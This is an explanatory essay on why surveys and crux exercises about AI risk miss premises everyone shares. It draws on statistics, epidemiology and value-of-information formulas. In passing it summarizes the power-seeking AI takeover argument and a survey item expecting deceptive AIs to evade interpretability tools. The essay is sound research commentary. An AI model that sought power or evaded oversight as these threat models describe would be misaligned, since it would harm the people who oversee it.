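# Why surveys detect disagreement but not premises nobody disputes

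## What surveys and crux exercises ask about AI risk, and what they can miss

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers collect their opinions and forecasts about how AI will develop and how dangerous it may become. In crux exercises, people who disagree about the danger try to find the beliefs that divide them. Researchers and policymakers use both methods to work out what the case for worrying about AI rests on. Because both methods depend on comparing people's views, they are good at finding disputes but can miss a premise that everyone accepts, even when the whole case depends on it.

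To see the difficulty, suppose someone sends a survey to 100 AI safety researchers, who work on preventing harm from advanced AI. The survey has four items, each a question or a statement.

| Item | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers will learn to control AI systems more capable than humans before anyone builds such systems. | 50 agree, 50 disagree |
| 2 | AI systems will outperform human experts at nearly all intellectual work by 2040. | 90 agree, 10 disagree |
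| 3 | Permanently losing control of AI systems more capable than humans would be a disaster for humanity. | 100 agree |
| 4 | In what year will takeoff begin? | 100 answers, from 2027 to 2060 |

Takeoff means a supposed period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

The researchers split evenly on control, nearly agree about 2040, and differ by more than thirty years on when takeoff will happen. But these results don't show whether the 100 expect AI systems to have goals, because no item mentions goals. They also don't show whether all 100 expect a takeoff, because item 4 covers only its timing.

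### The argument behind the items

The usual argument for AI risk runs roughly as follows. Companies and governments will build AI systems more capable than people because such systems will be very useful. The systems will pursue goals. Nobody has a reliable way to make those goals match what people want, so some systems will have goals that differ from ours. Power helps with almost any goal, so such a system has a reason to gather power and to stop people from switching it off. If it succeeds, humans lose control of their future and may die.

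Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the argument into six premises. A premise is a statement that an argument needs in order to reach its conclusion. In Carlsmith's version, by 2070:

1. it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are both powerful and agentic;
2. there will be strong incentives to build them;
3. it will be much harder to build aligned systems (roughly, ones that try to do what their makers intend) than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
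4. some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways;
5. the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power;
6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Carlsmith gave each of six premises a rough probability and arrived at about 5% for the conclusion. Because the conclusion depends on all six, doubt about any one of them lowers its probability.

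The word "agentic" brings goals into this list early. In these arguments, a goal is an outcome that a system steers towards across different situations. A program that finds the cheapest flight whichever website is down, and keeps trying when the airline changes its prices, has a goal in this sense. An agent is a system that people describe as choosing actions to reach goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives Carlsmith's own wording, in which the systems "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world. So anyone who accepts the first premise has already accepted that the systems will have objectives. People dispute whether real AI systems fit these definitions, and the definitions don't settle it.

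*Big Picture AI Safety* summarizes 17 interviews conducted with AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Two of the experts stressed that only systems with enough agency are worrying, since most disaster scenarios require an AI with long-term goals. Seven accepted to some degree the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.

### Three ways of mapping opinion

Opinion surveys collect attitudes. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,260 responses from AI researchers, collected in the summer of 2024. Respondents chose risks and benefits from lists, rated their agreement with statements, and answered an open question about what worried them most. About 3% named existential risk, and 11% named malicious use. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts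 to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Of these experts, 37% agreed that "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives".

Field then looked at which answers tended to go together and found two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and others saw it as an agent that humans can't control. This kind of analysis can only group statements that people rate differently. If all 111 respondents had given a statement the same rating, it could not have been placed in either cluster, even if both views relied on it heavily.

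Some surveys ask for probabilities instead of attitudes. The best-known example is the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked, among other things, for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%. More recently, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* asked people due to attend a summit on existential risk in 2026 a similar question about the years before 2100. The median of the 59 published answers was 25%. Such a number sums up a respondent's view of the whole argument, so two people can both answer 25% for quite different reasons.

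Crux exercises are meant to find the reasons. A crux is a belief that would change a person's view on a larger question if it changed. Suppose one of the 100 researchers expects AI to end badly, but would stop expecting this if convinced that item 1 is true. Item 1 is then a crux for that researcher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise with 22 people, some domain experts and the others generalist forecasters. The organizers brought them together because they disagreed about how much risk AI poses to humanity over the next century.

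Researchers can also look for cruxes without bringing people together. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of hypotheses in AI alignment, which the research center CHAI announced in August 2019 as a map of "key and controversial" ones. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning from hundreds of podcast interviews and to match optimists about AI risk with pessimists. For each pair, the models listed "divergences", which are incompatible claims about the same proposition. One pair was Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, so neither point is on their list of divergences. The list is mostly about how gradually AI will gain its abilities and whether people could recover from a failure.

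### Why a premise that everyone holds might matter

This section examines the claim that all these exercises compare people and therefore cannot detect premises that all of them share. A shared premise here is one that every respondent in a given sample accepts, whether or not anyone has stated it. The claim does not imply that shared premises are false. Many are surely true, and most arguments would be unreadable if people spelled out every one.

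People can be misled when they treat an argument's survival under criticism as evidence for all its premises. Suppose that critics spend ten years objecting to Carlsmith's argument, but they all accept the first premise, that powerful and agentic systems will become feasible, and dispute only the other five. Some objections fail and others lead to repairs, which strengthens the argument on incentives, alignment and power-seeking. The first premise has exactly as much support as it had at the start, because nobody tested it. An outsider who hears that the argument has survived a decade of scrutiny could easily miss this.

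Some members of the AI safety field think this might happen there. *Big Picture AI Safety* warns that everyone in its sample was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. Eight of the 17 participants thought the field was too insular, and four thought that many of its members don't think enough for themselves. One, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer to others and "don't even realize they're deferring". These complaints come from a handful of insiders who were asked about the movement's mistakes, so they are a reason to look for the problem but don't measure its extent.

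Koçak and colleagues measured something related, which is how often speakers leave premises unstated. Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI that they extracted from the podcasts, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts but left out about four in ten of their value judgments and definitions. The researchers take this to suggest that speakers consider these uncontroversial or self-evident. They used language models to reconstruct the missing premises on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent, so the exact share depends on that assumption. An unstated premise also need not be a shared one, since a speaker can take for granted something that the next guest would deny. Still, if most expert arguments about AI have unstated premises, it would be surprising if both sides shared none of them.

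Anyone who uses the invented survey to decide what to study next will probably choose item 1, where the researchers are split. That may well be the right choice, but the survey doesn't help them compare item 1 with a question about goals.

### Four situations that look alike

"Stays out of sight" covers several different things, and the claim is much more plausible for some of them than for others.

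(a) *The premise is an item, and all agree.* Item 3 is the example, and its premise is visible because the table lists "100 agree." Real surveys produce similar results. Fewer than 1% of the AI researchers who answered O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that AI could have no positive impact on people's lives. O'Donovan and colleagues reported this as a finding, next to a figure of 36% for the British public. Items 1 and 2 do not belong anywhere in this scheme. Item 2 is popular, but ten people reject it, so it is not a shared premise by the definition above.

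(b) *The premise was a candidate item, and the authors dropped it because everyone would agree with it.* Suppose the invented survey once had a fifth item: "A machine could in principle be more capable than any human at every intellectual task." The authors tried it on ten colleagues, all ten agreed, and the authors cut it to save space. Grace and colleagues also needed to keep their survey short, so they gave most of their questions to only some of the respondents. They tested new questions in interviews before sending out the survey, and in a trial like that an author would notice that everyone gives an item the same answer. The authors then know about the premise, as perhaps does anyone who has seen their drafts, but readers of the results do not.

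(c) *Nobody thought to ask.* The invented survey has no item on whether systems more capable than humans will be agents with goals of their own. Suppose all 100 researchers and the authors believe they will, and nobody ever thought of asking about it. Then there is no draft of the question and no discarded item to find.

Field's method shows how a survey can miss an undisputed premise even when its author is careful. Field started with 42 interviews in which AI experts had heard the standard arguments for existential risk and given their views. He used a language model to extract the objections, kept the nine most common, and rewrote them as statements to agree or disagree with. This is a sensible way to find out what people dispute, but the list could not include a premise to which none of the 42 objected. The premise about goals was included because some of them had objected to it, and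 37% of respondents agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, which shows that AI experts at large are far from unanimous on it. The invented 100 agree on this point only by stipulation, and a different sample might not.

(d) *The wording of another item assumes the premise.* Item 4 asks for the year in which takeoff will begin, so any year given as an answer assumes that there will be a takeoff. Linguists call this assumption a presupposition, a statement that must be true for a question to have a correct direct answer. The 100 answers give different dates, but all of them assume that takeoff will happen, although nobody asked whether it would.

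A survey instrument is the whole set of items, definitions, answer options and instructions that respondents receive. An assumption can be in any of these, and sometimes it is stated openly. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point, then asked how good or bad its effects would be. They asked about rapid progress directly, describing the argument that AI that does nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, and asking how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was about an even chance, and researchers that divided would have had trouble with item 4.

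Much of the public dispute over the 2023 survey was about the survey's design rather than the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues object that it treated respondents as experts with privileged knowledge of the future and left no room for other ways of framing risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect effective altruism, a movement whose funders have supported the survey's organizers, influenced the framing of the questions on existential risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should include the question. More answers to the same questions would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the questions should have been.

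The same premise can be in more than one of these situations. Nobody asked the invented 100 whether there will be a takeoff, so that premise may be a case of (c) as well as (d). A critic who reads item 4 slowly can find the takeoff premise in its wording, but could reread all four items many times without finding the premise about goals.

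## Why a premise everyone holds drops out of the statistics

Most of what analysts do with survey answers starts from their variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. For an item with two possible answers, the variance depends only on how many people agree. Write 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree", and let p be the share who agree, which is also the mean. Everyone who agrees is at a distance of 1 − p from the mean, and everyone who disagrees is at a distance of p. Averaging the squares gives

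p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

In the invented survey, the researchers split evenly on whether developers will learn to control advanced AI in time, which gives that item a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the maximum for a yes/no item. The item about AI outperforming human experts by 2040 has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. All 100 researchers agreed that permanently losing control would be a disaster, so the variance of that item is 1 × 0 = 0.

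### Correlations, clusters and regressions

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether people who think losing control would be a disaster are also more doubtful that developers will learn to keep it. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. To compute it, the analyst multiplies together each respondent's distances from the mean on the two items, averages these products over all respondents, and divides the average by the product of the two items' standard deviations. If everyone gives the same answer on the disaster item, every respondent's distance from its mean is zero, and so is the item's standard deviation. The correlation is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

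An undefined correlation is different from a correlation of zero. If two yes/no items have a correlation of zero, people who agree with the first and people who disagree with it are equally likely to agree with the second. Nobody disagreed with the disaster item, so the analyst has no second group to compare and the correlation is undefined.

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying attitudes that would explain why certain answers go together. It starts from the correlations between every pair of items, so the analyst has to remove a constant item first. Cluster analysis groups people with similar answers, usually by measuring the distance between each pair of respondents. If everybody gives an item the same answer, every pair is at distance zero on it, so keeping or deleting the item doesn't change the groups. Field's two clusters would likewise be the same with or without such an item.

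Regression, which predicts one answer from others, has a similar problem. Suppose an analyst models each person's level of worry as a + bx, where x is 1 for people who accept some premise and 0 for people who reject it. If everyone accepts the premise, x is always 1, and the data determine only the sum a + b. The answers would look the same whether the premise was responsible for most of the worry or none of it.

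Near-unanimity also makes correlations unreliable. Clark and Watson (1995), in *Constructing Validity*, a guide to writing psychological questionnaires, repeat an example in which 199 people answer "true" to two items and one person answers "false" to both. The two items have a correlation of 1. If that one person changes one answer to "true", that item becomes constant and the perfect correlation disappears. Because one respondent can change the result this much, analysts have reason to distrust an item well before agreement reaches 100%.

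### Why test designers delete the items everyone agrees on

Designers of tests and questionnaires routinely act on this distrust through item analysis. They try a draft on a sample of people and delete the items that don't distinguish well between them. Clark and Watson advise removing true/false items that 95% or more of respondents answer the same way, partly because such items convey little information and partly because they tend to correlate weakly with everything else. They see little point in writing an item like "Sometimes I am happier than at other times", because virtually everyone will agree with it.

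The advice to drop questions that everyone answers identically is good for many purposes. Such questions don't help rank people by how anxious they are, for example. But readers go wrong when they take the remaining questions as a fair picture of what people know or believe.

School tests, for example, tend to lose questions on material that students have learned well. According to ASCD's *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality* (1999), an article for teachers, American test developers usually dropped items that 80% or more of students answered correctly, because those items do little to spread out the scores. But students often do well on an item because their teachers thought the material was important and taught it thoroughly. The better teachers teach a topic, the less likely it is to stay on the test, so a list of what schools teach based on the final test would omit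 much of what they teach best.

In *Development and Psychometric Properties of a Questionnaire Assessing Self-Reported Generic Health Literacy*, Domanska, Bollweg and colleagues (2020) also removed two questions that nearly everyone answered correctly. Their health questionnaire, which they tested on 625 adolescents in Berlin, included ten questions of fact. More than 95% of the adolescents knew the emergency number, and about as many could answer a question about the leaflets that come with medicines. Knowing whom to call in an emergency is surely as important as anything in the eight questions they kept, but it doesn't help to distinguish one Berlin teenager from another.

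Attitudes can disappear in this way as well as facts. *Attitudes towards people with mental disorders* describes a scale for measuring stigma that began with 22 statements, which 266 people rated from 1 to 6. The researchers deleted nine statements because average agreement was too low. One of these had a mean rating of 1.47, so hardly anyone agreed with it. That near-universal rejection is arguably good news about how people see mental illness, but the final ten-item scale does not record it.

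Clark and Watson warn that before deleting a lopsided item, researchers should check it in varied samples that cover everyone the questionnaire is for. Few undergraduates would say they have belongings they can't account for, but the same item may be quite informative among psychiatric patients with dissociative disorders. Likewise, an item about whether AI systems will have goals might be useless for telling the 100 invented safety researchers apart but very useful among AI experts in general, who were divided on it in Field's survey.

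Item analysis is a limited explanation here, because surveys of AI researchers mostly report their items one at a time and don't add them up into a score. That leaves no statistical need to delete questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. But space is limited, and an author with room for only one more question will probably prefer one whose answer isn't obvious.

### If everyone smoked

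Epidemiologists face the same problem when they study the causes of disease. They often use case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, and cohort studies, which follow a group over time to see who falls ill. Both look for differences between the sick and the healthy. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, such studies would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would be equally common among the sick and the healthy, so the only differences left to find would be in how susceptible people are.

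Pearce (2010), in *Epidemiology in a Changing World*, illustrated the argument numerically with a hypothetical population of 10,000 in two periods. In both periods, 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get lung cancer, and only the number of smokers changes. The last column of the table extends the calculation to a period in which everyone smokes.

| | 50% smoke | 90% smoke | Everyone smokes |
|---|---|---|---|
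| Cases among smokers | 1,000 of 5,000 | 1,800 of 9,000 | 2,000 of 10,000 |
| Cases among non-smokers | 100 of 5,000 | 20 of 1,000 | no non-smokers |
| Variation in lung cancer explained by smoking | 8.4% | 2.0% | none |
| Cases due to smoking | 82% | 89% | 90% |

The correlation between smoking and lung cancer is 0.29 in the first period and 0.14 in the second, and the variation explained is the square of the correlation. The share of cases due to smoking is the share that would not occur if nobody smoked. At the non-smokers' rate of 2%, a population of 10,000 would have 200 cases. In the first period there are 1,100, so smoking accounts for 900 of them, or 82%. In the second it accounts for 1,620 of 1,820, or 89%. As smoking spreads, it causes a larger share of cases but explains less of the difference between people who get the disease and people who don't.

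Phenylketonuria is a real example close to the last column. The disease requires both a certain gene and a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of protein. Nearly everyone eats such a diet and very few people have the gene, so nearly all the variation in who gets the disease is genetic. Yet, as Pearce notes, doctors prevent it by changing the diet for the first few years of life. If everyone had the gene and diets varied, the disease would look purely nutritional, although its biology would be the same. Percentages of variation have to add up to 100, so when the gene accounts for nearly all of it, almost none is left for diet. The percentages of cases caused by each factor can add up to more than 100, because every case depends on both the gene and the diet.

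An important cause can explain little of the variation between individuals even when exposure is far from universal. Marmot (2001) reports in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer in a study of British civil servants, although 95% of those deaths were among smokers. The 7% is so low mainly because most smokers die of something else. That is a different reason from the one in Pearce's table, but it is still grounds for caution about assuming that a factor matters little because it explains little of the variation.

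### Differences and levels

Rose distinguished two questions that people easily confuse: why some members of a population have higher blood pressure than others, and why high blood pressure is common among London civil servants and absent among Kenyan nomads. Individuals vary to about the same extent within each group, and perhaps for the same mostly genetic reasons, so fully explaining the differences between individuals could still leave the difference between the groups unexplained. Rose concluded that the causes of individual cases of a disease may differ from the causes of its rate in a population. Pearce thinks this goes slightly too far. Where everyone smokes, smoking is a cause of each smoker's cancer and of the high cancer rate, but not of the variation between individuals.

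Pearce's version applies quite well to arguments. Suppose each of the 100 researchers estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by multiplying two probabilities, the chance that advanced AI systems will have goals and the chance that humans will lose control of them if they have goals. All 100 put the chance of goals at 90%. Half of them put the chance of losing control at 10%, and the other half put it at 50%. Their estimates of catastrophe are then 9% and 45%, with a mean of 27%.

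An analyst with all of these numbers would correctly find that views about control explain all of the disagreement. But suppose new evidence persuades all 100 to lower the chance of goals from 90% to 30%. The estimates fall to 3% and 15%, and the mean falls from 27% to 9%. Views about control still explain all of the disagreement, and the premise about goals still explains none of it, even though changing that premise cut the mean by two thirds.

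Real respondents don't usually multiply so neatly, and some probably choose a number first and find reasons afterwards. The example needs only the weaker assumption that people would worry less if they stopped believing the premise. If they would, the fact that opinion divides over control doesn't show that concern about AI rests mainly on views about control.

### Spread says nothing about a shared error

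If the shared premise is false, the amount of scatter in the answers can't reveal the error. An algebraic result called the diversity prediction theorem shows why.

Three forecasters estimate how many years it will take before an AI system can run a company unaided. They say 28, 30 and 32. The right answer turns out to be 10. All three had assumed that computing power would get cheaper at its old pace, and it got cheaper much faster. Their average forecast is 30, which is wrong by 20 years, so the squared error of the crowd is 400. Individually they are wrong by 18, 20 and 22 years. The squares of these are 324, 400 and 484, and the average individual error is 402.67. The diversity of the forecasts is their variance: they are 2, 0 and 2 years from their own average, so it is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2.67. And

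400 = 402.67 − 2.67.

The crowd's error always equals the average individual error minus the diversity. To see why, call a forecast x, the average forecast m and the true value t. The distance from a forecast to the truth is the distance from the forecast to the average plus the distance from the average to the truth:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (x − m)², (m − t)² and a cross term, 2(x − m)(m − t). The cross term vanishes when we average over all the forecasters, because differences from an average sum to zero. The average individual error therefore equals the diversity plus the crowd's error, which rearranges to give the theorem.

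The diversity does not depend on the true value t. If the right answer had been 30, the same three forecasts would have had the same diversity of 2.67, and the crowd would have made no error. A reader who sees only 28, 30 and 32 can't tell whether the crowd was right. The false assumption about computing shifted all three forecasts by roughly the same amount in the same direction, and shifting every number equally doesn't change the variance.

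People sometimes cite the theorem in praise of diverse groups, since for a given average individual error, more diversity means a smaller crowd error. But average individual error differs between groups, so agreement isn't necessarily a bad sign. Three well-informed forecasters may agree closely because all of them are close to the truth. Whether agreement is evidence depends on how people came to agree.

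### Surveys also report averages

Survey reports also give the share of people who agree with each item, so readers who look beyond the variance can still find the disaster item.

Some surveys exist mainly to report agreement. Researchers have asked climate scientists whether human activity is warming the planet, and the best-known result is the very high share who say yes. Following the rule to drop items that 95% of people answer alike would have removed that result.

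Anthropologists have a method, cultural consensus theory, that treats agreement as data. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed it in *Culture as Consensus* to help a fieldworker who asks people about their culture, gets conflicting answers, and knows neither the right answers nor who is well informed. The theory assumes that people who know a subject will agree with each other more than people who are guessing. Tennis players, for example, give more similar answers to questions about tennis than non-players do.

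The theory makes three assumptions. Every question has one correct answer for the whole group. People answer independently, so that they agree only because each of them knows some of the correct answers, apart from lucky guesses. And each person has a fixed level of competence D, the probability of knowing the answer to any given question. Suppose two people have competences D₁ and D₂ and each question has L possible answers. They give the same answer if both know it, or if at least one has to guess and they happen to coincide. Adding up the possibilities, the chance of a match is

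D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L.

The fieldworker can count how often each pair of people match and work backwards to their competences. For true/false questions, D₁D₂ is twice the share of matches minus 1, so if two people match on 34 of 40 questions, or 85%, the product of their competences is about 0.70. One pair's matches don't show which person knows more, but a group has many more pairs than people, so the fieldworker can look for the set of competences that best fits all the matches. The fieldworker then estimates the correct answers, giving more weight to more competent people.

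Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students, who answered 40 true/false questions of general knowledge. The estimates of the students' competence, made without the correct answers, correlated at 0.93 with their actual scores. The method also recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. With only four of the students, two of whom did rather poorly, it recovered 37.

This method can handle unanimous items. They add a match to every pair of respondents, which slightly raises everyone's estimated competence. In that respect the method is almost the reverse of item analysis, and it shows that researchers can study agreement statistically.

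The method got only one question wrong, about the last name of the star of the film *Spartacus*. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students answered Burton, and the method produced the same answer. Because it infers knowledge from agreement, it can't distinguish a mistake that most people share from knowledge. If a group gave identical answers to every question, each pair would match every time and the formula would assign everyone a competence of 1, even if all the answers were false.

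### Somebody has to write the item

A survey can only average answers to the questions it includes, and survey writers tend to choose questions that people disagree about. Even Romney and colleagues did something like this when they selected 40 questions of middling difficulty from a pool of 300, which left out the facts that practically every student knows. This was reasonable for their purpose, since a test that everyone passes would have been little help in checking whether the method could distinguish good informants from bad ones.

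*What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, CaML's report on a survey of what it calls "controversial questions in alignment", shows the same preference and its limits. CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning) works on getting AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. It first asked a panel of 14 researchers to rate 14 statements on an 11-point scale, then posted 15 statements on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, where they received 1,444 votes in all. For each statement, CaML looked at the lean (the average answer, from −5 for strong disagreement to +5 for strong agreement) and the standard deviation.

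Answers from the forum's voters varied most on the statement "Non-human suffering is neglected by the AI safety community". The standard deviation was 3.1, close to what it would be if answers were spread evenly over all 11 points of the scale. Other statements drew much less disagreement. Only 3 of 73 respondents agreed that work on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) was on track, and 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will evade the tools researchers use to study a model's inner workings.

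The most popular idea was that alignment should promote compassion in AI systems, alongside honesty and helpfulness. Of those who voted on it, 89% agreed, with a lean of +2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.9. This supports the objection, because the survey set out to cover controversies, yet the lean showed broad agreement once it included a question that most people would say yes to. But the agreement was not complete, so the statement was not a shared premise by the definition used here, even among the people who voted.

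But this was also the one statement that CaML did not put to its panel of 14 researchers. Several of them work on animal welfare or suffering risks, and the panel may well have been unanimous about compassion. The survey has a figure for the other group but no lean or standard deviation for the panel, because the panel was not asked. The difference has nothing to do with how much either group agreed.

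CaML sensibly chose controversies to start a discussion and learn where the field is uncertain, which would help it decide what to research next. It also said it would like to see better research on both consensus and controversy. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the voters were self-selected and some interpreted terms such as "neglected" differently. Those faults don't affect the comparison between an item that was on one list and missing from the other.

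### Which of the four situations this explains

The statistics best explain situation (b), in which researchers consider an item and drop it because everyone would agree. They cut it because its answers have zero variance, or are expected to. Trying out the invented survey's fifth item on colleagues was an informal item analysis, and the Berlin researchers did a formal one when they removed the emergency number.

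When a survey includes a premise and everyone agrees with it, the premise drops out of the correlations, the clusters and any account of what divides people, but it still appears in the table of percentages. Readers who skip the table and go straight to a section on what drives disagreement will miss it, partly through their own fault.

Where nobody thought to ask, as with goals in the invented survey, there are no answers, so there is no proportion p from which to calculate the variance, p(1 − p). Whatever leads people to think of some questions and not others keeps the premise out of the statistics. Epidemiology has the same difficulty. Pearce points out that researchers can study a near-universal cause well once somebody suspects it, provided that a few people are not exposed. Too often nobody suspects it. Lack of exercise, for example, has become so ordinary that it takes some knowledge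 of history to notice how much has changed.

The premise that takeoff will happen is the hardest to detect statistically, because it is built into the wording of another item, which asks when takeoff will begin. Answers to that item differ by decades, so it has enough variance to pass any item analysis, and an analyst could correlate it with anything else in the survey. Someone searching the results for suspiciously uniform answers would have no reason to flag it.

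## Why the search for cruxes passes over shared premises

Two people who argue about AI risk can find where they disagree without calculating variances or correlations, by talking until they find a double crux. A double crux is a belief they disagree about, where each would change their view on the larger question if they changed their mind about that belief.

Suppose Priya and Tom are among the 100 researchers in the invented survey. Priya is very worried that AI will cause a disaster, and doubts that developers will learn to control advanced systems in time. Tom is much less worried, and thinks developers probably will. Control is a double crux if each of them would adopt the other's view of the danger after being persuaded of the other's view of control. In that case, they can stop arguing about disaster and look for evidence about control.

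Priya and Tom also agree that advanced AI systems will have goals. Priya would stop worrying if she stopped believing this, so it is a crux for her. But it can't be a double crux, because a double crux has to be something they disagree about. The definition excludes every shared premise, including those that both views depend on.

Passing over shared premises is fine if Priya and Tom only want to settle their disagreement. It becomes a problem when someone else reads their list of double cruxes as a list of what the worry about AI depends on.

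### An exercise that scored its cruxes

Conversations like this one produce cruxes but don't show how much each one matters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to measure this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which gives the full results of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The collaboration ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and a version of the report appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The forecasts date from just after the release of GPT-4, and the same people might well give different ones now.

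Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven were skeptical. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were domain experts. Everyone debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On each call, the two summarized each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes.

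The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organizers turned the most promising ones into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which will have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated how likely each participant must think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

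### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person should expect to change a belief on learning the answer to a question. As an example of a good question, Rosenberg and colleagues describe one for a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. This person gives the crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the chance of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the chance rises to 29.7%. These numbers fit together, since

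0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The simplest way to measure the value of the answer is to average the size of the two possible changes. There is a 20% chance that the participant's estimate will fall by 18.8 percentage points and an 80% chance that it will rise by 4.7 points. The expected change is

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5 points.

More generally, let p be the probability of the crux and g the gap between the two conditional estimates, here 29.7 − 6.2 = 23.5 points. If the crux happens, the estimate moves by (1 − p)g, and if it doesn't, the estimate moves by pg. The average is

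p(1 − p)g + (1 − p)pg = 2p(1 − p)g.

The expression p(1 − p) also gives the variance of a yes/no item, but here p is one person's probability rather than the share of respondents who agree. The table shows what happens if the participant becomes more confident in the crux but keeps the same two conditional estimates.

| Probability of the crux | Overall chance of catastrophe | Gap between the conditional estimates | Expected change |
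|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.0% | 23.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 18.0% | 23.5 points | 11.8 points |
| 90% | 8.6% | 23.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 99% | 6.4% | 23.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 100% | 6.2% | 23.5 points | 0 points |

When a participant is 99% sure of the crux, learning the answer is worth about half a point, and at 100% it is worth nothing. Yet the gap between the conditional estimates is as large as before. Someone who is certain of the crux and puts the chance of catastrophe at 6.2% would put it at 29.7% if the crux turned out to be false. That person's low estimate therefore depends heavily on a belief whose value of information is zero.

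VOI is therefore useful for choosing which questions to ask next, given what a person now believes, but it is a poor guide to which beliefs that person's conclusion depends on. A belief's VOI and its importance to the conclusion differ most for the beliefs people feel surest about, which often include shared premises.

The organizers used a more complicated formula than the average change, because they thought that going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than going from 15% to 18%. Write C for the crux and U for the catastrophe. The formula starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the divergence of a new probability q from an old one r is

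D(q, r) = q log(q / r) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − r)).

VOI is the average divergence of a person's new belief from the old one:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)).

The logarithms are base 10, as the code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* shows. The result is the expected improvement in a forecaster's score from learning the answer, if the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

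In the example, VOI is 0.0127. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% probability could gain at most 0.244, by learning for certain whether it will happen, so the crux is worth about 5% of the maximum. If the probability of the crux rises to 99%, VOI falls to 0.0011. At 100% it is zero, because the first divergence is between two equal probabilities and the second has a weight of zero. Switching to the logarithmic scale therefore doesn't change the result for a premise that someone is certain of.

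### Value of discrimination

The answer to a question can inform two people without bringing their beliefs closer together. So the organizers also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much two people should expect the gap between their beliefs to change when they learn the answer.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, put this formula into words. If one person gives the catastrophe a probability of a and the other gives it b, their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a), the divergence in both directions. VOD is their disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer:

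VOD = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if C + (1 − w) × disagreement if not C].

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. To get it, the organizers convert both probabilities to odds, multiply the odds, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can, will arrive, and Bob gives it 1%. Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%, but both would say 60% if they knew AGI was coming. If they knew it wasn't, Alice would still say 60% and Bob would say 0.4%. Their disagreement is 1.28 now, would be 0 with AGI, and would be about 1.53 without it. Odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel out, so the weight is one half and

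VOD = 1.28 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.53) ≈ 0.52.

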